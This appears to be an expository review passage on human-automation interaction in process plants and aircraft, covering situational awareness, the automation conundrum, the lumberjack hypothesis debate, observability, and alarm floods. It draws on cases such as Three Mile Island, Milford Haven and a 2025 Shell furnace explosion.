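Endsley and Kiris found that people had lower situational awareness under automation, and that low awareness went with slower decisions after the automation failed. How much control people kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely reason for the loss was the shift from active to passive processing of information.

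The evidence makes this conclusion most likely, but not certain. Long-term skill loss cannot explain the result, because skills built up over years do not disappear during a laboratory task. But changing how much a person controls can also change how much they trust the system and how closely they watch it. Low SA was also only associated with slow decisions, not shown to cause them.

Strauch cites work by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one. But automation can sometimes help people think. In a study Bainbridge described, pilots flying with an autopilot reported more planning when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. They reported less planning when the difficulty lay in the conditions outside, perhaps because the autopilot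 was handling them.

Short periods of automation may also do little harm to performance. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 young adults complete four cycles of ten minutes by hand, ten minutes with one task automated and ten minutes by hand again. Their performance was no worse after automation than before it. However, the participants later reported only 50 percent of the small deviations in automated tracking, 40 percent in monitoring and 25 percent in fuel management, so they evidently missed or forgot much of what the automation had done. Ten minutes is also far too short to test what happens to an operator's skill over years.

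### Losing feedback

A person working a valve by hand notices when it needs more turning than usual. An automatic controller removes this clue. It can also "camouflage" a fault, as Bainbridge put it, by counteracting it so well that no trend appears until the process is beyond control.

Suppose the tank develops a leak that grows every day. The simple controller described earlier would let the level sag a little, but many controllers also correct for errors that persist, and one of these would bring the level back to 3 meters each time. The inlet valve would have to open further to replace the lost water:

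| Day | Water level | Inlet valve opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 m | 20% |
| 2 | 3.0 m | 40% |
| 3 | 3.0 m | 60% |
| 4 | 3.0 m | 80% |
| 5 | 3.0 m | 100% |
| 6 | Falling | 100% |

A supervisor who watches only the level sees nothing unusual for five days. By the time the level falls, the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. An operator turning the valve by hand would have known on the second day that something was wrong.

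In the 1980s, one of the four engines on a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to San Francisco lost power, and the uneven thrust pushed the nose to one side. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit. Once the autopilot was no longer flying, the aircraft went into a steep, spiraling dive. The pilots recovered and landed safely. The investigators faulted the captain for not monitoring his instruments, but Strauch notes that they did not discuss how hard it is to watch an automated system for hours.

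### Misunderstanding the automation

Operators of automated systems need a mental model of the automation as well as one of the process. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a 2000 presentation, Endsley listed remarks that suggest a pilot's model has failed, including "What is it doing now?" and "Why is it doing that?" She blamed such failures on complex systems, displays that do not make changes obvious, and training that leaves out rare modes.

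One of her examples was a Boeing 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in the 1990s. The crew wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart labeled "R". They entered "R" in the flight management system, a computer that steers the aircraft along a programmed route. Its database used "R" for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned left, away from Cali, and the crew did not notice for more than a minute. They spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened, then turned back toward the correct course while still descending.

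The pilots were busy with the computer throughout, so boredom does not explain the accident. They had a reasonable but false belief about what one letter would do. Closer monitoring might have helped them notice the turn sooner, but it would not have explained why the aircraft was turning.

The same distinction matters for a Boeing 777 that crashed on approach to San Francisco in 2013. As on the DC-10, the crew failed to notice that the speed was wrong, but this autothrottle was working as designed. It had entered a mode in which it no longer controlled speed, and Strauch reports that neither the pilots nor their instructors knew it could do so. Estimating how often the autothrottle malfunctions would therefore not have prepared the pilots for what happened.

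According to *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Ken Funk and his co-workers found in a 1999 review that two of the biggest factors in automation-related accidents and incidents were inadequate understanding of the automation and the automation's failure to show what it was doing.

### The automation conundrum

In 2017 Endsley combined these findings into what she calls the automation conundrum, which *Ironies of artificial intelligence* restates. As designers add automation and make it more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it become less likely to know critical information or be able to take over when needed. Adding automation here means having it perform more functions, run for longer, work at a higher level or carry out longer sequences of tasks.

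Endsley presents the conundrum as a summary of decades of research, but the experiments described here support some parts of it better than others.

| Claim | Evidence | Measured or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving more of a decision to automation lowers SA | SA scores in the 1995 navigation task | Measured in the laboratory |
| People miss more failures after longer periods of automation | The gap between constant and variable automation after about 20 minutes | Measured over minutes, inferred for months and years |
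| People miss more failures when automation is more reliable | No significant difference between routines that caught 56 and 88 percent of malfunctions | Inferred for highly reliable systems |
| Lower SA makes it harder to take over | Low SA went with slower decisions after a failure | Association measured, cause inferred |

The claim about reliability matters most for real plants and aircraft, but these experiments tested it least. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could also limit performance after a total failure of automation that was 99 to 100 percent reliable, but the automated routine they tested was never more than 87.5 percent reliable. The checking calculation gives a reason to expect the effect, since rarer failures take more checks to find. Testing it directly is difficult because a participant might have to work for weeks to encounter a single failure.

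The conundrum also concerns what happens after automation fails, and the whole system can become safer even as operators get worse at handling failures. Suppose an older controller fails 10 times in 10,000 operations and an alert operator prevents an accident in 8 of those cases, leaving 2 accidents. A better controller fails only once in the same number of operations, and its out-of-practice operator has a 40 percent chance of preventing an accident. Expected accidents fall from 2 to 0.6, even though the operator is half as likely to handle any given failure.

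Accident rates in aviation are consistent with a trade of this kind. Strauch recalls that two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States when Bainbridge wrote. When he wrote his review, the most recent fatal commercial jet accident there had happened four years earlier, in San Francisco. He attributes the improvement to more reliable equipment, better procedures and training, closer oversight, and systems that warn pilots of mountains and other aircraft. Because so much changed at once, we cannot tell from the lower accident rate whether pilots became better or worse at taking over.

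## Does more automation always make failures harder to handle?

The lumberjack hypothesis in human-factors research predicts that a higher degree of automation improves the joint performance of people and machine and reduces people's workload while the automation works. It also predicts that performance suffers more when the automation fails, hence the name: taller trees fall harder. The proposed reason is that operators lose situational awareness (SA).

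In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a system that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. The more of the work the system does, the faster and more accurate the surgeons should be, and the more their performance should drop if the system breaks down or makes an error.

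The hypothesis concerns how much the machine does, while Endsley's automation conundrum also covers how reliable it is. The hypothesis applies only to failures of the automation itself. At the water treatment works, the controller might stop and leave the supervisor to move the valve, or it might keep running and open the valve by the wrong amount. A broken pump falls outside the hypothesis, because the controller may still work correctly and help the supervisor deal with it.

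### Combining 18 experiments

Wickens, Onnasch and their co-workers tested the hypothesis in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They gave manual control a rank of 0. One system ranked above another if it did more within the same stage, if it automated a later stage, or both. A tank controller that predicts an overflow and recommends a valve setting would rank above one that only predicts the overflow. These rules cannot rank a system that automates much of the analysis but little of the action against one that does the reverse, but none of the 18 experiments compared two such systems.

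The researchers then ranked the results within each experiment, counting any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. They compared the two sets of ranks using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose an experiment tests three versions of the tank controller. If manual performance after a breakdown gets significantly worse with each step up in automation, tau is −1. If only the most automated version is significantly worse than the other two, tau is about −0.82. The method ignores the size of a difference, so a two-second difference can count as much as a two-minute one. Few of the original papers reported the effect sizes needed for a finer comparison.

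| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | As automation rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Manual performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | Lower |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower |

The averages have the signs the hypothesis predicts, but only the result for routine performance is strong. The workload result narrowly misses the 5 percent significance threshold and the situational awareness result narrowly passes it, both on one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass. Of the nine experiments on breakdowns, five found negative correlations, three found correlations of about zero, and one found a positive correlation.

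Five of the 11 experiments showed SA falling with more automation, four showed no effect and two showed it rising. These results are hard to interpret because the measures of SA combined quizzes and questionnaires with indirect signs of poor awareness, such as following the automation's wrong advice. Counting such errors as lost SA is open to Dekker and Hollnagel's objection that the explanation becomes circular, since lost SA is then used to explain the same errors.

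The meta-analysis is best known for finding that losses grow when automation goes from gathering or analyzing information to also selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the degree of automation had an average correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggested that people understand and remember a situation better when they choose the action themselves. They recommended that designers keep people involved in selecting and carrying out actions wherever a human takeover could matter.

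However, only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The other seven experiments on breakdowns average −0.17, which is not significantly different from zero on the same test. The step from analysis to action may well be important, but the figure of −0.90 makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

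A simulated weapons task in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) gives the idea some indirect support. People responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found the target and the pilot kept control of weapon release than when the computer did everything. These responses were measured while the automation was working, so they don't show how well the same people would take over after it failed.

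### Do intermediate levels keep people involved?

Mica Endsley and David Kaber hoped that sharing the work between person and computer would bring some of the benefits of automation while keeping operators involved. They divided a control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting an option and carrying it out. They then assigned each function to the person, the computer or both to create a ten-level scale, different from Sheridan and Verplank's, that runs from manual control at level 1 to full automation at level 10.

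*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a test of all ten levels of automation with 30 university students. Colored boxes moved toward the center of a screen at different speeds, and the students had to eliminate them before they arrived. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for missing them. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

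Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation handed control back three times at random moments, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked SAGAT questions.

Even while the automation worked, no single level was best on both measures. Students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made all the decisions and the computer helped carry them out, but they missed the fewest at levels 7 and 8, where the computer generated the options or helped generate them.

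The results for recovery fit a simple trend even less well. Students recovered most slowly, and handled fewer boxes by hand afterwards, when they had been working at level 3 or level 8. These levels are far apart on the scale, but both involved lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought that the students were concentrating on future boxes and paying too little attention to what was happening at the time.

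Comprehension of the task was better at automation levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 than under manual control or at the other levels. Kaber and Endsley suggested that students had more time to follow the rest of the task when the computer took over or shared the selection of boxes. Perception and projection did not differ significantly between levels.

Level 8 therefore produced relatively good comprehension and poor recovery in the same experiment. A student might have understood which boxes mattered most without being ready to act when the computer stopped. This result weakens the claim that more automation makes failures harder to handle only by lowering SA. As in the complacency experiments, failures were far more frequent than in a real plant, with three in each ten-minute failure trial.

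*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later paper by Endsley and Kaber, also departs from the expected pattern, in which more automation reduces both SA and workload. In the coding that the 2014 meta-analysis used, degree of automation in this study correlated positively with both SA (+0.60) and workload (+0.80). Its correlation with recovery was almost zero.

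Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, added adaptive automation, which shifts control between person and machine during the task. They found better situational awareness when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or carrying out actions. This fits poorly with the theory that people stay aware by choosing actions themselves, although a person still has more to do when the computer helps with a decision than when it makes the decision alone.

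### The dispute over nuclear simulators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that results like these, whatever they showed, would carry over to real control rooms. In their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they observed that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had used participants other than students. In one of those four, military personnel worked on a task outside their expertise.

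These four experiments gave the hypothesis little support. Air traffic controllers showed no relationship between degree of automation and any of the outcomes, and airline pilots did better in routine work with more automation. But only the controllers' experiment measured manual performance after a breakdown. Researchers had therefore hardly tested the hypothesis on professionals, and the four experiments are only weak evidence that it is false for them.

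Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, also reanalyzed four older studies from realistic simulators of nuclear plants. In one, from 2009, the automation took the plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by to help if something failed. The researchers searched performance data, recordings and interviews for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and identified 17 probable cases. After plant experts reviewed these cases, the two researchers concluded that the decline they had expected had not occurred. But the study was designed mainly to examine other things, including staffing and displays.

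A 2002 experiment at the French utility EDF compared three versions of a computerized procedure system, which guides operators through the steps of a task and can carry some of them out. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, and there was no detectable effect on performance during failures, situational awareness or workload. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the system. The published statistics imply about six participants if each tried all three versions, or 13 if each tried one, so the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of performance or awareness.

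The main argument is over another 2002 experiment, this time with licensed operators. They tested a plant's pressure relief system using procedures at four degrees of automation, starting with manual, and at some point a valve failed to close. Response times and task performance did not differ significantly across the four degrees, and measured SA was higher with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

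Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment had not tested the hypothesis, because a plant valve had failed while the procedure system kept working. Automation that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to such a failure. Testing the hypothesis would have required switching the procedure system off without warning or making it recommend a wrong step.

This objection is hard to answer. In their 2018 table, Jamieson and Skraaning list the experiment's performance result under routine performance and leave the entry for manual performance after a breakdown blank. But in their later journal article, as Wickens and colleagues quote it, they say the study did not measure routine task performance. The uncertainty about how to classify the result makes sense if the valve failure was an emergency for the plant but routine work for the automation.

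Wickens and colleagues also questioned the SA measure, which asked operators how important various plant parameters were at a given moment. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The measure might therefore reflect general knowledge of the plant, though Jamieson and Skraaning reported that it responded to changes in scenario.

SA scores rose with automation, but the operators' own ratings indicated more out-of-the-loop trouble. Wickens and colleagues complained that Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. The ratings cannot settle the matter, because comparisons between SART and SAGAT show that self-ratings are poor evidence of what operators know. But the statistical evidence for the rise in SA was not strong either. Jamieson and Skraaning reported an effect size of 0.30 for SA and 0.20 for the ratings,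 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the differences in automation explain all the variation not due to other known factors. The 0.30 comes from a test for a steady trend across the four versions. Calculated in the same way as the 0.20, the effect size for SA is (3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63), or about 0.11.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect a loss in performance. Eight crews tried the different versions in each counterbalanced order. If eight crews each tried two versions, and the true difference between the versions were half the standard deviation of the crews' differences, a standard two-sided test would detect it only about 23 percent of the time. The actual experiment was more complicated, so its statistical power may have been higher or lower, but a nonsignificant result from a study of this size does not show that there was no effect.

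| | 2014 meta-analysis | Nuclear experiment with licensed operators |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Students in 14 of 18 experiments | Licensed operators |
| Tasks | Mostly laboratory tasks that students could learn quickly | Testing a pressure relief system in a realistic plant simulator |
| Failure | The automation stopped and people took over | A valve failed while the automation kept working |
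| SA measure | Quizzes, questionnaires and errors | Judgments of which parameters were important |
| Statistical power | Nine experiments on takeover, many of them small | Eight crews in each counterbalanced condition |

The meta-analysis gives moderate evidence that novices in a laboratory take over less well after a more automated system breaks down. Jamieson and Skraaning showed that more automated procedures need not make licensed operators noticeably worse at handling a plant fault, but handling a plant fault is different from taking over when the automation itself fails. Neither side had a direct test, in which a licensed crew loses its automation in the middle of a task. Wickens and colleagues accepted that the question remained open for complex workplaces.

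Jamieson and Skraaning make a stronger argument when they question whether real systems can be ranked by degree of automation. In a 1998 study, plant experts sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce that sorting from records of how often and how long automatic devices acted, and how often people did the work instead. They could justify almost any classification by changing what they counted.

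Airlines ran into a similar problem. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the FAA which found that several airlines had defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots and later dropped them. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features on and off separately, and the combinations cannot all be ranked from least to most automated. If a designer cannot say which of two cockpits is more automated, the designer cannot use the lumberjack hypothesis to predict which one will be harder to take over. The hypothesis still applies to simpler choices, such as whether to let a machine carry out the action it already recommends.

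Research on partly automated cars also has mixed results. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, and that studies disagreed about whether it changed their mental workload. Looking away could plausibly make drivers worse at taking over, but such studies can only test this if they include an automation failure.

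### When is the exchange worth making?

Even where the hypothesis is true, more automation can be the better choice, because it may reduce losses during routine operation as well as fail less often. A system's expected yearly loss is T = R + N × C, where R is the loss during routine operation, N is the expected number of automation failures in a year, and C is the average loss from each failure after the operator has done what they can.

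Suppose the treatment works has to choose between a system that recommends valve settings and one that also moves the valve:

| | Recommends settings | Moves the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Routine loss per year (R) | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Automation failures per year (N) | 4 | 4 |
| Average loss per failure (C) | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected loss per year (T) | $180,000 | $160,000 |

With the automatic valve, each failure costs 50 percent more because the supervisor is slower to understand it and take over. The works still saves $20,000 a year, since better routine operation saves $60,000 and the worse handling of four failures adds $40,000.

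More automation increases the total expected loss when failures add more loss than routine operation saves. This happens when N₂C₂ − N₁C₁ > R₁ − R₂, where 1 is the less automated system and 2 is the more automated one. If both systems at the treatment works fail equally often, the automatic valve is the worse choice above six failures a year. At four failures a year, it is worse if its average loss per failure exceeds $35,000. If the automatic valve also failed only twice a year, its total expected loss would be $100,000, and the argument for it would be much stronger.

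The laboratory results cannot provide these numbers. A correlation of −0.34 between ranks suggests that C tends to rise with automation, but it doesn't measure how much, and the choice of system depends on the amount. Two engineers who both accept the lumberjack hypothesis could therefore reasonably choose different systems.

Rare disasters also make the average loss per failure hard to estimate from experience. Suppose one failure in 1,000 with the automatic valve leads to contaminated water and an extra loss of $5 million, which the table leaves out. This adds $5,000 to the average loss per failure, raising it to $35,000, and eliminates the automatic valve's advantage. At four failures a year, the works would expect such an event once in 250 years, and until then its accounts would show the automatic valve saving money.

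## How can a control system hide its own state?

The harm an automation failure does depends partly on how soon the operator notices it. The operator learns about the plant from its signals, and these can fail in four ways. The plant may have no instrument for the quantity that matters. An instrument may give a misleading reading. A correct signal may arrive with so many others that the operator misses it. Or a display may make different things look so alike that the operator mistakes one for another.

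| Problem | At the water tank | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement | No meter on the outlet pipe, so a leak looks like heavy demand | Add a sensor, or calculate the value from other readings |
| Misleading signal | The display shows the valve opening that the controller ordered, but the valve has jammed | Measure the position of the valve itself |
| Too many signals | The high-level alarm sounds along with 80 others after a power dip | Remove or rank the less important alarms |
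| Look-alike displays | Three valves share a screen, and their labels differ by one digit | Separate the valves and give them distinct names |

An operator who pays closer attention may notice a misleading signal if another instrument contradicts it, but cannot make up for a missing measurement. One repair can also undermine another, since adding a sensor often adds alarms.

### Two tanks and one gauge

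Control engineers have an exact test of whether a set of measurements is sufficient. They call a system observable if they can work out its internal state from its outputs and known inputs over some period. Rudolf Kalman introduced the idea around 1960.

Two tanks have no inflow, and each drains through its own outlet at a rate proportional to its level. If the levels are x₁ and x₂, then dx₁/dt = ax₁ and dx₂/dt = bx₂, where a and b are negative numbers that describe how fast each tank drains. The only gauge shows the total, y = x₁ + x₂. In matrix notation, the system is dx/dt = Ax and y = Cx, with A = diag(a, b) and C = [1 1].

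A combined reading of 4 meters could mean 3 meters in the first tank and 1 in the second, or the reverse. But the rate at which the total, y, changes gives a second equation, dy/dt = ax₁ + bx₂. Combining this with y = x₁ + x₂ gives x₁ = (dy/dt − by)/(a − b) and x₂ = y − x₁.

Suppose a is −0.1 and b is −0.3 per hour, so the second tank drains three times as fast for the same level:

| True levels | Total now | Rate of change now | Total after an hour |
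|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m and 1 m | 4.0 m | −0.6 m per hour | 3.46 m |
| 1 m and 3 m | 4.0 m | −1.0 m per hour | 3.13 m |

If the gauge reads 4.0 meters and is falling by 0.6 meters an hour, the first level must be (−0.6 + 0.3 × 4)/(−0.1 + 0.3) = 3 meters.

The formula fails when a and b are equal because it divides by zero. If both are −0.2, a total of 4 meters always falls at 0.8 meters an hour, even if one tank is empty. Every later reading is also the same however the total is divided between the tanks, so neither waiting nor further computation can separate the levels. Engineers check for this by stacking C on top of CA to form the observability matrix, whose rows here are [1 1] and [a b]. Its determinant is b − a, and the two levels can be recovered only if this is not zero.

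A state can pass this test and still be invisible to a person. The supervisor of the two tanks sees only one number, 4.0. To work out the separate levels, the supervisor would have to estimate the slope from successive readings, remember both drainage rates and solve two equations, probably while doing something else.

The test also shows only whether a system is observable, not how hard its state is to estimate in practice. The error in x₁ equals the error in the estimated slope divided by the difference between a and b. With rates of −0.1 and −0.3, a slope error of 0.02 meters an hour makes the estimate of the first level wrong by 10 centimeters. With rates of −0.20 and −0.21, the same slope error makes it wrong by 2 meters, although the system is still observable.

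The calculation also depends on knowing how the plant behaves, which a fault may change. Suppose debris partly blocks the second tank's outlet, so b is −0.2 while the supervisor still believes it is −0.3. If the true levels are 3 meters and 1 meter, the total falls at 0.5 meters an hour, and the formula gives 3.5 meters and 0.5 meters. A computer that did the arithmetic continuously and displayed both levels would make the same mistake if it used the old drainage rate. The supervisor would then see two precise numbers and might not know that neither tank had its own gauge.

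### The light at Three Mile Island

During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, a control room light showed that a signal had been sent to close a relief valve, but not whether the valve had closed. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), mechanical malfunctions started the accident and human errors made it much worse. The valve opened as it should when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, but it stuck open when the pressure fell. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and the system kept losing coolant for more than two hours.

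The light did not depend on whether the valve had moved, so it gave no evidence of whether the valve had stuck. If a valve of this kind sticks open 1 time in 50 when it is told to close, an operator who sees such a light should still think there is a 1 in 50 chance that the valve is open. Even an imperfect sensor on the valve would be far more informative. If the sensor gives the wrong position 1 time in 100 and reads "closed", the chance that the valve is open falls to (0.02 × 0.01)/(0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99), or roughly 1 in 5,000.

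The plant also had no instrument to show how much water covered the reactor core. Operators judged the amount of coolant from the level in the pressurizer, a vessel connected to the cooling system, but that level could rise while the system was losing water through the open valve. They worried that the whole system was filling up and cut the emergency water injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the injection alone, even with the valve stuck open. On that finding, the lack of an instrument for water in the core mattered at least as much as the misleading light.

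Several other signals were hard or impossible to use. Some instruments went off scale because their designers had not intended them to follow an accident. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Operators testified to the President's Commission that a maintenance tag had covered the indicator light for an emergency feedwater valve.

Other investigations blamed the accident mainly on operator error. The commissioners agreed that the operators could have prevented serious damage, but thought operator error did not explain why the operators acted as they did. They found that training for serious accidents was greatly deficient and that the relevant procedures were confusing.

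The industry had also had a warning in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. Operators there also interfered with the emergency injection. The consequences were minor because the plant was running at only 9 percent power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer urged that operators get clear instructions for such an event, but they still had none when the Three Mile Island accident happened thirteen months later.

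At Three Mile Island, too, there were other indications that the valve was open, but the operators did not heed them because they trusted the light. The stuck valve was therefore more like the case of the two tanks with different drainage rates than the case of the two with equal rates. Operators could in principle have inferred the valve's position, but they needed training to recognize that falling pressure and a rising pressurizer level suggest an open valve.

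### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

A control system that measures a valve's position can still hide it if the measurement is wrong. On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists failings that include a control valve that was shut when the control system indicated it was open.

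In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to the official investigation report. That is one every 2.4 seconds on average. If each operator had needed 30 seconds to read an alarm, decide what it meant and respond, they could have dealt with 44 between them. If they had picked those 44 at random, the chance of any one important alarm being included would have been only 16 percent.

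The HSE found that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticized the refinery's maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The alarm rate in the last 11 minutes cannot explain what people did in the previous five hours, when they had more time to find the closed valve or stop the unit.

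The control panel's graphics probably matter more for those hours, because they lacked the necessary overviews of the process. An overview could have compared the liquid entering part of the plant with the liquid leaving it, and a growing difference would have been a clue that a valve was shut. The *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* by Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues (2025), written for the particle accelerators at Fermilab in the United States, includes displays of this sort, called "comfort displays", which show the highest level of information to the whole crew.

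More than 100 alarms went off early in the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The firm that designed the plant had recognized this danger but never resolved it. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so even on a normal day a new one was harder to notice.

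A lack of alarms can also mislead an operator, as it did before the 2003 blackout in North America, when the alarm software in a grid control room stopped working.

### How many alarms are too many?

Most of the numbers that engineers use to judge alarm systems come from two documents. EEMUA 191 is a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British-based industry body. ISA-18.2 is a standard first published in 2009 by the International Society of Automation.

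EEMUA 191 gives separate benchmarks for normal running and for the period just after something goes wrong. Each applies to a single operator:

| Situation | Alarms | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| Steady operation | 1 every 2 minutes | Probably too demanding |
| Steady operation | 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Steady operation | Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
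| First 10 minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Excessive, and the operator will probably stop using the alarm system |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |

ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a notice to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response, so a message that needs no response is not an alarm. By the standard's usual measure, an alarm flood starts when more than 10 alarms reach one operator in 10 minutes and ends when the rate drops below 5 in 10 minutes. The standard recommends that floods make up less than about 1 percent of the time. If the two operators at Milford Haven shared the alarms equally, each received about 125 in 10 minutes, more than 12 times the number that starts a flood.

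Averages can conceal bursts of alarms, so both documents need a limit on bursts. An average of one alarm every 10 minutes, or 144 a day, looks acceptable, but 100 of those could arrive in a single 10-minute period. The 1 percent target has a similar weakness. One percent of a year is about 88 hours, so a plant could meet the target and still have an alarm flood in every serious emergency.

The thresholds are rules of thumb based largely on industrial experience, and the number of alarms is only a rough guide to the work they cause. Ten alarms from one failed pump may require a single familiar action, while two that seem to contradict each other could occupy an operator for half an hour. The thresholds are more useful for identifying an alarm system that nobody could use than for showing that a particular operator will cope.

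### How people respond to alarms

False alarms make operators less likely to respond to alarms, even when the alarms come slowly enough to read. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes an experiment in which participants worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were genuine. Most participants responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were genuine.

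Responding to alarms only as often as they are genuine is a poor strategy if participants cannot tell which ones are genuine. When 75 percent are genuine and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, responding to every alarm is right 75 percent of the time, while responding to a random 75 percent is right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 percent of the time. The loss may be larger in a plant, because ignoring a genuine alarm usually does more harm than checking a false one. But trained operators may do better than people in a laboratory, because they can often check an alarm against other instruments.

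Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, looked for early signs in operators' responses that they were in trouble. They had 92 people, mainly master's students in chemical engineering, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group of 23 had a basic alarm system. A second group had a version that filtered out less critical alarms, a third also had on-screen procedures, and a fourth had all of this plus an AI decision-support system.

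Every participant faced three faults. In the first, automatic pressure control failed in a methanol tank, and participants had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow-starting backup. In the third, a temperature control failed and set off an alarm flood. Participants had to keep the reactor running without overheating for 18 minutes, the time a colleague outside the control room was expected to take to fix the cause.

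Amazu and colleagues took their data from the simulator's logs, including how quickly people switched to manual control, how many procedures and plant diagrams they opened, and which alarms they silenced or acknowledged. A real plant can record most of this without attaching sensors to anyone. The researchers identified some measures that helped predict whether a response would succeed, using logistic regression and then a Bayesian network.

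The way the study measured response time and overall performance limits what its predictions mean. In the first scenario, response time ran from the start of the fault to the participant's last adjustment of the nitrogen valve. A control room could not use that measure as a live warning, because nobody can tell which adjustment is the last until later. The study also graded overall performance by rank. The fastest quarter of participants to recover counted as "optimal", the next quarter as "good" and the rest as "poor", so about half would have been graded poor even if everyone had recovered safely.

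The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of an alarm flood. Only the third fault caused one, and that fault was also more complex, occurred in a different part of the plant and gave operators a different goal. The number of alarms is hard to interpret because a flood may lead an operator to make mistakes, and mistakes also set off alarms. The researchers treated the count partly as an outcome of the operator's actions.

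The comparison between groups is easier to interpret, because each group had one more form of support than the previous one. But with only 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, such as one from filtering alarms. Most participants were also about 25 years old and had not spent years learning which alarms in their own plant they could ignore.

### Three valves on one screen

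On June 4, 2025, an engineer at the Shell Polymers plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, opened the wrong valve, and a furnace exploded six minutes later. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) released its final report in September 2026. Chemical Processing, a trade publication, reports that nobody was killed or seriously injured, but Shell put the property damage at $95 million.

gHale's *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (2026) gives a detailed account of the findings. The furnace turned ethane into ethylene, and its hot gas normally flowed on to a quench tower that other furnaces shared. Workers had shut two motor-operated valves, one after the other on the same line, so that they could clean solid carbon out of the furnace's pipework. While the furnace was returning to service, both valves were open at the same time. Four other furnaces were still producing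 flammable gas, which flowed backward from the tower into the idle furnace and reached its lit pilot flames.

The engineer's screen showed three nearly identical valves on one diagram of the safety system's logic. The valves had separate positions and unique tags, but the tags differed only in the last digit. The labels were unclear, and the system did not require confirmation before it opened a valve. A message that named the valve and warned that its partner was already open would have given the engineer something to check. A generic "Are you sure?" might not have helped, since the engineer presumably had no doubts about the choice.

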